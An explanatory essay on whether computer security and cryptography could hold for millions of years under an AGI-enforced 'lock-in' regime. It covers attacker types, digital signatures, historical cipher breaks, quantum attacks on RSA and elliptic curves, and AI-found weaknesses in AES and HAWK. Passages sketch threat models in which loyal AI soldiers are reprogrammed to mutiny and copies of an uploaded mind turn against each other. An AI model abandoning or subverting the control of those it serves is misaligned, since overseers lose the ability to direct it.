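# Could computer security and cryptography hold against every attacker for millions of years?

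## What would permanent security require, and against whom?

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers and their data under the control of the people entitled to run them. Cryptography is the mathematics and engineering of hiding messages from outsiders and letting readers check who sent them. People in these fields usually plan for years or decades. For example, a bank wants its payment system to stay secure until the next upgrade, and an army wants its codes to stay unbroken until a campaign ends.

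Some authors who write about the distant future think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could keep one regime in power for millions of years. They call this lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, is very likely to persist for a very long time. A regime that runs on software lasts only while nobody else takes over the software, so anyone who predicts that such a regime will last is also predicting that its computer security will hold.

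### The claim and its authors' doubt

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). With digital error correction, they argue, an institution could preserve a detailed statement of its goals, or a whole artificial mind, without losing any information. They think engineers with enough time and money could also build AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully. A "dominant institution", meaning one that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it, could then use such systems to hold off everyone else. They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone will do it. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepted complete stagnation would rarely meet anything new enough to unsettle its values.

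Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, conceded in *Weak point in most important century* (2021) that his case was "pretty hand-wavy". The careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out in *Stable totalitarianism* (2024) that every past totalitarian regime has ended because of outside force, internal resistance or a drift in values. It judged permanent ones not particularly likely, partly because of the technical obstacles.

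Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the causes of past regimes' collapse. Other states defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no other states to fear. Software could also replace leaders who die and are succeeded by people who think differently, and AI soldiers built to be loyal would not join coups as human soldiers and police do. These arguments are reasonable, but each replaces a political weakness with software that has to stay as its makers left it. If somebody can rewrite the AI soldiers' software, mutiny is possible again, and the whole army could change sides in an afternoon.

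When discussing how little control over its population a dominant institution might need, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write, "Our main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity." They add that some hacks might cause worldwide trouble if power is highly centralised, but not if it is decentralised. This uncertainty also affects their general case against disruption, which they rate as "solid", because that case relies on loyal AI systems to keep watch and on spare copies of everything important, and someone might take over the computers that hold them.

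Error correction does not protect stored data from attackers the way it protects it from accidents. If a file is stored in many copies and read by majority vote, the chance that random damage flips the majority shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. This calculation assumes that errors strike the copies independently, which is roughly true of errors caused by cosmic rays and worn-out disks. But an attacker who finds one flaw in a program can use it on every machine that runs the program. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly independent parts fail together. Being able to protect data from accidents for a million years is therefore weak evidence that anyone could protect it from attackers for that long.

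### Four kinds of attacker

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they can do and what must be protected from them. For a regime meant to last, it helps to sort the attackers by how they get access.

Outsiders have no authorized access, so they must break in. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a system that let someone do what its rules forbid. Under a dominant institution, outsiders would be poor and closely watched, but they would have a very long time and would need to succeed only once.

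Stronger defenses against outsiders don't stop insiders, who misuse access they already have. An engineer, or an AI system doing an engineer's job, might copy a secret or leave a flaw in place for an accomplice to exploit.

Successors can inherit access lawfully and then use it for a different purpose, without setting off any alarm, because every password is correct. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's time in power. If that is right, dictators who didn't age could still lose power in most of the other ways they do now.

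Rival copies of the same person are a new kind of attacker. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks this regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference, but the copies might turn on each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human goals are partly about the person who has them, so each copy might pursue its own happiness at the others' expense. Each copy of Stalin might also want to be the one in charge, and it would know everything the original knew, including how he guarded against plots. For such reasons, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer purpose-built AI systems to copied humans, and add resets and majority votes among copies as a check.

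These classes require different defences, and a defence that is perfect against outsiders may do nothing against a successor. People also move between classes. Once an outsider steals the right password, no computer can distinguish them from an insider.

### What has to stay secure

American law lists three things that security should provide. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to information. The statute includes authenticity, which means that information really comes from its stated source, under integrity. So does the current text, which the US standards agency NIST quotes in its glossary. It is better to separate the two here, because a forged order can arrive unaltered.

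Of these properties, lasting rule depends more on preventing forgery and tampering than on secrecy. Rebels who could read every order the regime sent for a century would escape some arrests and win some ambushes, but one forged order that the whole army accepted as genuine might be enough to end the regime. The same goes for code. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, describes software that resets a community of digital people to an earlier state whenever specified things change, such as who is in power or which religion dominates. Someone who could edit that list of triggers could decide who rules, while reading it would reveal only a little about the regime.

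Most secrets also need protection for only a limited time. A troop movement, for example, is no longer secret once the troops have arrived. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft NIST guide, Barker and Barker (2025) treat the lifespan of information as a measure of its sensitivity and give examples ranging from 10 minutes to 10 years. Exceptions include the location of hidden backups and the internal details of an AI system that an enemy could study for weaknesses. A regime with many such secrets would have a harder task.

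The regime has another advantage, which is that a method of authenticating orders only has to stay secure while it is in use. If someone breaks an encryption method in the year 3000, they can read every message that eavesdroppers recorded under it. But breaking an authentication method that the regime retired in 2900 would not let them issue orders. Replacing each method before an enemy breaks it is much easier than choosing one that nobody ever breaks, though the regime has to notice in time that a method needs replacing.

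One exception is the regime's stored copy of its original AI. In MacAskill's version of the scheme, the regime reloads this copy to check whether later systems still follow the constitution, so the copy must still be the same after a million years. As each authentication method became outdated, the regime would need to authenticate the copy again with a new one. If anyone substituted another file even once without being noticed, every later generation would preserve the substitute.

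Availability conflicts with the other requirements. The simplest way to avoid losing the means to command a system is to keep many copies in many places, but each additional copy gives attackers another opportunity to steal it.

### How a computer checks an order

A key is the secret number on which an encryption or signature scheme depends. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need, on average, about five trillion years to find the right one, so blind guessing is a minor worry even on the timescale of lock-in. Mathematical shortcuts and theft are more serious worries. Barker and Barker warn that when an organisation uses approved methods properly, breaking into the system that holds the key may take less time and money than attacking the cryptography.

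In a symmetric cipher, such as the widely used AES, both sides hold the same secret key. This suits two parties who trust each other, but it suits an army badly. If the same key both creates and checks the proof that an order is genuine, every soldier who can check an order can also forge one. In an army of ten million robot soldiers, an attacker could steal the key from any one of them and forge orders to the rest. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using two matching keys, one that the owner keeps secret and one that the owner publishes. RSA and elliptic-curve schemes work this way. Their safety depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a given mathematical problem takes too long to solve. Here, the problem is working out the secret key from the published one.

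Suppose the high command wants to send this order: "Garrison 12, move to the northern depot by 06:00 on 3 May. Order 4417." Its computer first puts the text through a hash function, a procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same string. It then combines the string with the secret key to produce a digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can check. The garrison's computer hashes the order it receives and uses the published key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If someone changed "northern" to "southern" along the way, the hash differs and the test fails. The order includes a date and number because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine order and resend it the following year.

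A successful test shows only that somebody who had the secret key signed exactly these words. It does not show who that was, or whether they should have had the key. The garrison must also trust its own copy of the published key and its own checking program. These are its root of trust, the key, code or device that the rest of a system relies on and cannot itself check. All four kinds of attacker can exploit these limits. An outsider might steal the secret key, and an insider might tamper with the checking program. A successor receives the key at a ceremony, and a rival copy may have had the key all along.

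In his blog post *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier described how hackers obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, forged the tokens that prove users' identities, and got into email accounts, some of them on US government networks. They needed no advance in mathematics. The key should never have left a protected hardware module, and Microsoft's system accepted it even though it had expired. Retiring old keys therefore helps only if every machine rejects them afterwards.

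### How safe is safe enough?

Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal break, p, never changes. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime needs (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.5, so p must be about 0.0000007, or 7 in 10 million. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from natural causes, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 10 in 10 million per year. By that estimate, the regime's computers would have to be slightly safer from hostile takeover than humanity is from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics combined.

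Routine key replacement alone would make permanent security demanding. Barker and Barker suggest replacing private signing keys every one to three years, mainly because of the risk that someone obtains them. On that schedule, a million years would require between 330,000 and a million replacements. If each replacement had a 1 in 100,000 chance of putting the key into the wrong hands, the expected number of such losses would be between three and ten. A slower schedule would mean fewer replacements but would give thieves longer to work on each key.

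Those who think defence can win have two good answers to the arithmetic of constant risk. One is that the risk can fall over time. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. If the chance of falling is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later period, the chance of never falling is about 81 percent. The other answer is that the risk in one year is not independent of the risk in the next, because a design either contains a fatal flaw or does not. A regime with an even chance of having a flawless design has an even chance of lasting, however many years go by. Both answers require the risk to keep shrinking towards zero, so they fail if even a small risk persists, such as the risk of botching a key replacement.

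The answer also depends on what counts as failure, and people who argue about permanent security often have different standards in mind. The strictest is that nobody ever breaches the system. A looser one allows breaches as long as the regime detects them, removes the intruder and restores what was there before. The loosest requires only that nobody ever overthrows the regime, by computer or otherwise, and a regime with poor computer security might meet it through overwhelming force. Meeting the strictest standard doesn't guarantee meeting the loosest, because a successor can change the whole regime without breaching the system.

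The figure of 7 in 10 million applies to overthrow, so a regime that suffered one breach a year could still meet it if no more than about one breach in 1.4 million proved fatal. The regime therefore has to be able to recover from breaches, and Barker and Barker's account suggests that this is hard. They call an undetected compromise the worst kind. When a thief takes the secret key at the top of a system, everyone who relies on that system has to obtain and install a new root, typically by expensive physical procedures. Somebody must have the authority to order this, and the machines must have some way to recognise that authority once the old key is worthless. An attacker can target that mechanism too, and one who reaches it first can install their own root, which the regime's security will then protect.

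## How long have cryptographic schemes lasted so far?

A regime that plans to replace each cryptographic method before an enemy breaks it needs to know how long such methods last and how much warning it will get. There is little history to judge from, because cipher machines are about a century old, public-key cryptography is about 50 years old, and nearly all the open research on breaking either dates from after 1975.

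Cryptographers often call a scheme broken when someone finds an attack that takes fewer steps than the designers promised, even if no computer could ever carry it out. In *Too Much Crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2019) wants to call a scheme broken only if someone could carry out a successful attack now or in the near future. The table follows this narrower use. For example, it lists SHA-1 under 2017, when researchers produced a forgery, rather than 2005, when others first described how to make one.

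| Scheme | Proposed | Broken | Years | Cause | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma (cipher machine) | 1918 | 1932 | 14 | Hidden structure, careless procedure and a spy | Some weeks' work by a Polish mathematician, using documents a German clerk had sold |
| DES (symmetric cipher) | 1977 | 1998 | 21 | Faster hardware | 56 hours on a machine that cost under $250,000 |
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack (public-key encryption) | 1978 | 1982 | 4 | Hidden structure | Feasible on computers of the time |
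| RC4 (symmetric cipher) | 1987 | 2001 | 14 | Hidden structure, and faulty use in Wi-Fi | A few hours of listening to a busy Wi-Fi network |
| MD5 (hash function) | 1991 | 2004 | 13 | Hidden structure | About an hour on a large server |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 1995 | 2017 | 22 | Hidden structure, then faster hardware | About 2^63 hash computations |
| Rainbow (digital signatures) | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | Hidden structure | 53 hours on a laptop |
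| SIKE (public-key encryption) | 2011, as SIDH | 2022 | 11 | Hidden structure | About an hour on one processor core |

The median time from proposal to break is 14 years. The list includes only broken schemes, so this figure doesn't measure how long schemes last in general.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, used a fairer sample: all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum cryptography competition. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. He counted a scheme as broken if breaking its smallest version was known to be easier than finding a 128-bit AES key. He lists 33 of the 69 as broken after six years. Some of these were broken only in theory, but researchers broke many of the others on real computers, several in under a minute.

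Expert selection helped less than one might hope. Of the 48 schemes that survived the first round, NIST picked 28 for the second. Cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers, later broke 10 of those but only 2 of the 20 that NIST passed over. They may have worked harder on the favourites. If so, the 20 rejected schemes look safe mainly because few people have attacked them.

### DES: trying every key

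The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key, giving about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. For two decades nobody admitted to building a key-finding machine. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built one for under $250,000.

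The machine worked on a contest message whose opening words were public. Each search unit on its custom chips took a key from its own range, decrypted a small piece of the message with it, and checked whether the result could be ordinary text. Nearly every key failed, and the unit tried the next one. When a key passed, an ordinary PC tested it more strictly. Rambus' *DES Key Search* reports more than 37,000 units, which together tested over 92 billion keys a second. They found the key after 56 hours, having searched about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken four and a half days.

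The attack exploited only the short key of DES, so the remedy was a longer key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. In contests that began in January 1997, volunteers took 3.5 hours to find a 40-bit key, 13 days for a 48-bit key and about nine months for a 56-bit key, although the teams and ciphers differed. Triple-DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, made such a search impractical again.

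This break was also predictable. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's observed at the time that forecasts of the machine's cost, some from the 1970s, had been right. Yet five weeks before the announcement, a senior US Justice Department official was still denying that the FBI could crack DES.

### MD5 and SHA-1: two messages with one hash

A digital signature covers only the hash of a message, so two messages with the same hash share a signature. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible messages than hashes. Someone who hashes random messages with an n-bit hash can expect to find a collision after about 2^(n/2) messages, which is 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

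The successful attacks use a planned search, rather than random guessing, to find two messages with the same hash. The attacker chooses a pattern of bits in which the messages will differ, then traces how the difference spreads through the function's many steps, looking for a route on which later differences cancel earlier ones. The attacker sets parts of both messages so that the early steps are certain to follow this route, and varies the rest until the later steps happen to follow it too. This leaves a small difference in the function's internal state, which a second pair of message blocks cancels. The attacker can then append any identical text to both messages, and the hashes will still match.

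Suppose a staff officer drafts orders for the high command. The officer prepares two orders with the same hash, one for a routine inspection and one telling the garrison to open its gates. The data that makes the hashes match is hidden in a part of the file that nobody reads. The commander signs the first order. The officer attaches the signature to the second, and the garrison's computer accepts it. This method doesn't help an outsider who intercepts an honest order. The outsider would need to find a second message with the same hash as one somebody else wrote, which is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5.

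The spyware Flame, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Chinese researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, but part of Microsoft's system still signed with MD5. SHA-1's users had plenty of warning, because the 2017 collision refined an attack from 2005. Aumasson notes that it took about as much computation as researchers had predicted in 2005.

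### SIKE: an old theorem

In SIKE, two parties agree on a secret by walking between elliptic curves, curves whose points can be added by a fixed rule. Each step is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that preserves this addition. Bob starts at a public curve and, in the smallest version of the scheme, takes 137 steps with three choices at each. His secret key is the list of choices, one of about 2 × 10^65 possible lists. He publishes the curve where he ends up. He also publishes where his walk sends two particular points, because Alice needs these to calculate the shared secret.

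Finding Bob's walk from his final curve alone still seems to be hard. The two extra points gave him away, as Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed in July 2022. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, explained their method, which in outline goes like this:

1. Guess the next digit or two of Bob's secret.
2. Use the guess and the published points to glue two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional surface, then follow a chain of further surfaces that the points dictate.
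3. See whether the last surface splits back into two curves. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that it will if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong it almost never will, because only about one such surface in 10^129 splits.
4. Keep the guess that passes, and go on to the next digit.

The attacker can now check the 137 choices one at a time, as with a combination lock that clicks whenever one wheel is in the right place. The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in less than an hour on one processor core and the largest in about 20 hours. A later attack broke the largest in 11 seconds, and longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

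Kani's theorem was 14 years old when other mathematicians proposed the scheme that became SIKE, and 25 years old when Castryck and Decru used it to break SIKE. Specialists had always worried about the extra points, but NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition only weeks before the attack. A second team reported in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that it had found a similar attack independently, although one member had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project.

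### Why schemes fail, and with how much warning

Most of the breaks in the table exploited hidden structure. Public-key schemes are particularly at risk because the owner of the secret key must be able to do easily what everybody else finds hard, and designers usually arrange this by disguising an easy problem. Merkle and Hellman scrambled an easy puzzle about adding up numbers with a secret multiplication, and Adi Shamir found a way to undo the scrambling. In Rainbow, the disguised problem was a set of equations that the secret key's owner could solve.

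These failures are also the hardest to plan for. Users had 21 years' warning before DES was broken and 12 years' before SHA-1 was. With SIKE, they had no warning that persuaded anyone in charge. Enigma was worse still, because the German armed forces kept using it for more than 12 years after the Poles had broken it. A regime can forecast the price of chips and retire a cipher accordingly, but it can't forecast which forgotten theorem someone will use to break one.

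Sometimes the designers are the attackers. In 2006 NIST published a standard for Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not show how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number connecting them, and could then use about 32 bytes of a machine's output to predict everything it generated afterwards. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 pointed to the US National Security Agency (NSA) as the source of the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had replaced one of the points in its firewalls with their own. A regime that builds a secret entrance into its own cryptography likewise risks intruders taking it over.

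A faulty implementation has a flaw in the program or chip that carries out the mathematics, rather than in the mathematics itself. A flaw called ROCA made chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generate prime numbers of a special form for their RSA keys, which let attackers work out the secret key from the published one. Because of it, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards in 2017. Aumasson quotes Ian Grigg and Peter Gutmann's view that cipher failure is orders of magnitude less likely than any other risk to a commercial system. If they are right, the table lists rare events and leaves out most of the break-ins that matter.

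### What has survived

Some schemes have done much better. RSA dates from 1977, and nobody has found a fast way to break it on an ordinary computer, though users have had to lengthen their keys as factoring methods and hardware improved. AES is the most impressive case. Two Belgian cryptographers submitted it to a NIST competition in 1998 under the name Rijndael. Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the 15 entries were publicly broken within 12 months. Rijndael won and now protects much of the world's data.

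AES scrambles each block of data by repeating a simple procedure, called a round, 10 times for a 128-bit key and up to 14 times for a 256-bit key. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds and measure their progress by the number of rounds. The designers of AES described an attack on 6 rounds in 1998. By 2000, other researchers had attacked 7 rounds for the longer keys, but their attacks were far from practical.

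Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had made the best attack of its type on 7-round AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still covered only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and it needed the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought the model's failure to find anything stronger was perhaps more significant. That is fair, but the model spent only about a week on the problem, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

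*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes the best-known attack on full AES. The attack finds a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 steps, less than four times faster than the 2^128 needed to try every key. For a 256-bit key, it is about three times faster than trying every key. This broke AES by the stricter academic definition, but users didn't need to do anything in response.

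Luck isn't the only reason for this. Both sides of a symmetric cipher hold the same key, so the cipher needs no disguised easy problem and its designers can aim to leave no pattern at all. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, repeats a former Bletchley Park codebreaker's remark that cryptography mixes "mathematics and muddle", and argues that public-key schemes give an attacker much more mathematics to use. Aumasson thinks that attacks on modern symmetric designs level off once researchers have thoroughly studied how differences spread through them. He is confident enough to propose cutting AES-128 from 10 rounds to 9 to save energy, though he concedes that nobody can prove that attacks won't get substantially better.

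### What 28 years can prove

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a scheme will be broken next year from the number of years it has gone unbroken. Suppose AES has a fixed yearly chance of being broken, and that before looking at the record we thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n years without a break, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). AES has been public for about 28 years, so its estimated chance is 1 in 30. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of 7 in 10 million, and 1 in 30 is about 48,000 times that.

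Under the same assumptions, the chance that AES survives another m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That gives AES an even chance of lasting 29 more years and about 1 chance in 34,000 of lasting a million more.

These figures are not a serious estimate of the risk to AES. The rule ignores everything that cryptographers know about the design, and it starts by treating a 90 percent yearly chance of a break as just as likely as a chance near zero. Most importantly, it leaves out the possibility that no practical attack exists. If we had given that possibility a 10 percent chance in 1998 and applied Laplace's assumptions to the other 90 percent, 28 years without a practical attack would have raised it to 76 percent, and AES would probably last a million years.

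But that result depends on how quickly someone would have found a flaw. If a flawed AES had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken each year, it would be almost as likely as an unbreakable one to survive 28 years, and the 10 percent rises only to 10.3 percent. The record rules out an AES that was easy to break, but it does little to distinguish an unbreakable cipher from one that will last 500 years, which is the distinction that matters for a regime meant to last a million years.

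Bernstein describes a published model at the opposite extreme, in which every scheme is breakable and the chance of finding the break approaches 100 percent as people spend more time looking. He objects that no evidence could count against this model, because a broken scheme confirms it and an unbroken one could still be broken later. The optimist's belief that AES has no practical flaw has a milder version of this problem, since a break would refute it but no amount of time without one could prove it.

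Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how long schemes last, because ciphers break when people work on breaking them. If AI systems did as much cryptanalysis in one year as humans did in the previous 28, that year would be a much harder test than any so far. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, survived two years of expert review before an AI model halved its effective key length with 60 hours of work.

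Finally, the public record leaves out any breaks that were kept secret. IBM's designers knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, the method of tracing differences that later defeated MD5, but kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. The lack of a published break of AES therefore doesn't prove that nobody has broken it.

### Does attacking schemes make them stronger?

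Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, sees the history of broken schemes as good news. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a scheme should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and change in response to new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. She sees AI as a powerful new tool for finding weak assumptions and building stronger ones. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but readers can assess her argument without taking her word for it.

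Most of the 33 broken schemes on Bernstein's lists failed before anyone relied on them, and the purpose of the competition was to find such weaknesses early. Hash functions have also improved. SHA-256 mixes its input much more thoroughly than its predecessor SHA-1, and Aumasson writes that cryptanalysts seem to have given up looking for collisions in it.

How far ahead Goldwasser's argument applies depends on how quickly the risk falls. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly risk after n years without a break falls only in proportion to 1/n, so the risks add up without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the yearly risk started at the same 1 in 30 but fell in proportion to 1/n², the chance of never breaking would be about 36 percent. A few decades of data aren't enough to distinguish these two curves, so the argument supports optimism about the next scheme and the one after it,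 but it doesn't give a reason to expect the risk to fall fast enough for a million years.

The argument also concerns a community that keeps changing its schemes, which is risky because a replacement starts with no track record and new schemes break most often. Schneier thinks the newer lattice schemes are easier targets than RSA, partly because people have studied them for less time. A regime could limit this risk by requiring every order to carry signatures from both an older and a newer scheme, so that a forger would have to break both.

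Goldwasser credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open research and independent review. People who found a flaw usually had good reason to publish it, because doing so made their careers. Under a dominant institution, a rebel who found a flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret, and a loyal researcher might be afraid to report it. The institution could have its own AI systems attack its ciphers, but if they came from the same original, they might all miss the same flaw.

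## What have quantum computing and AI done to today's schemes?

Most websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break both, but nobody has built one. In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in public-key schemes that an attacker could exploit with ordinary computers.

### Breaking RSA by finding a period

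An RSA user publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N into those primes can calculate the user's secret key. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor N quickly by finding how often a certain sequence repeats.

For N = 21, we can pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2, and divide each power of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 6. This means that 2^6 − 1, or 63, is a multiple of 21. It also equals (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9, so 7 and 9 must contain the factors of 21 between them. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3, which gives 21 = 7 × 3. The method fails if the period is odd or if one of the two bracketed numbers is a multiple of N. It then has to start again with another number, but for an RSA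 key at least half of the possible starting numbers work.

With a 2,048-bit N, a common size for RSA, the period can have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a quick way to find it on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. To factor 21, it would put nine qubits into an equal combination of all the exponents from 0 to 511 and calculate their remainders in one pass. It would then measure the remainder. If the result was 4, only the exponents that give 4 would remain in the combination, which are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on, always 6 apart.

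Reading the exponent now would give only one of these at random. The machine first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most of the possible readings cancel out. The readings that remain likely are close to multiples of 512/6, such as 85 or 427. A reading of 427 gives the fraction 427/512, which is very close to 5/6, and the denominator 6 is the period. Some readings give the wrong period (256 suggests 2), but an ordinary computer can test each answer, and the quantum computer can be run again if the answer fails.

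The same trick works on elliptic curves. The published key is a point P, which the owner made by adding together s copies of a standard point G, where s is the secret key. For any whole numbers a and b, the sum aG + bP stays the same when a goes up by s and b goes down by 1, because this adds sG and subtracts P, which are the same point. The sums therefore repeat in a regular pattern, and a quantum computer that finds the pattern can work out s from it.

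Longer keys, which worked for DES, don't protect RSA much against a quantum computer, because doubling the key's length multiplies the computer's work by only about eight. AES and modern hash functions have no known repeating pattern like the one a quantum computer would use to break RSA. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, only speeds up guessing.

### How large a machine?

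Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers expect to need hundreds of noisy physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it again to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed hardware of the same quality as in 2019, so the whole twentyfold reduction came from better methods, which take longer to run.

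Elliptic curves are an easier target because their keys are shorter. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could find a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. They withheld the details but published a cryptographic proof that they had them. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on NIST's mailing list, Marcel Tiepelt called the numbers "not so surprising" because they were of the same magnitude as the fully documented RSA estimate of 2025. At about the same time, a team from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that 26,000 qubits made from single atoms could find such a key in days.

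Existing machines are far smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in one array in 2025, but they had not yet linked the atoms to run a calculation. Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no quantum computer able to break codes exists and that one could be years away.

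The estimate of the quantum hardware needed to break RSA fell a thousandfold in 13 years, mostly because researchers improved algorithms and error correction. An intelligence service that watched only its enemies' laboratories would have missed most of this progress. The DES example in Section 2 was reassuring because people could forecast the price of a machine that would break the cipher, but it applies only partly to quantum computers. An attacker still has to build the hardware, but nobody can say in advance how much will be enough.

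### What the new standards rest on

In August 2024, NIST published ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Two computers can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The security of both depends on how hard it is to solve a problem called learning with errors.

A toy version has two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 9, and arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The exact equations are 3x + 5y = 6 and 6x + 11y = 4, which are easy to solve. But the owner adds a small error to each answer, +1 to the first and −1 to the second, and publishes 7 and 3. Someone who treats the published equations as exact gets x = 15 and y = 6, which are far from the secret numbers. With two unknowns, an attacker could try every pair, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and keeps remainders after division by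 3,329.

Mathematicians picture this as a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Without the errors, the published answers would be a point on the grid. The errors move them slightly off it, and the attacker has to find the nearest grid point. For a lattice with no special structure, the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

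ML-KEM's lattice does have special structure. A system of 512 equations in 512 unknowns would normally have 262,144 coefficients to generate and multiply. The designers arranged them in a table of four square blocks. Within each block, every row after the first is the row above moved along one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps round. The first rows of the four blocks, with 256 numbers each, therefore determine the whole table. Cryptographers call this a module lattice, and the standards use it because it makes the calculations much faster.

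The structure also gives attackers something to exploit. The official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, cited as reassuring the fact that the best known attacks did not use it. In June 2026 a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticized that passage and objected that talk of "module structure" pointed readers to only one part of what an attacker could target. Five months later Anthropic published an attack that did use the structure.

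### AI against HAWK and AES

HAWK, the signature scheme mentioned in section 2, also uses lattices, but differently. The public sees a disguised version of a very simple lattice, and the secret key removes the disguise. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that advanced to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

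Two months later Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a way of moving the lattice so that every point lands on another point. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK. The symmetry reduced the expected effort of recovering a key in HAWK-256, the smallest test version, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

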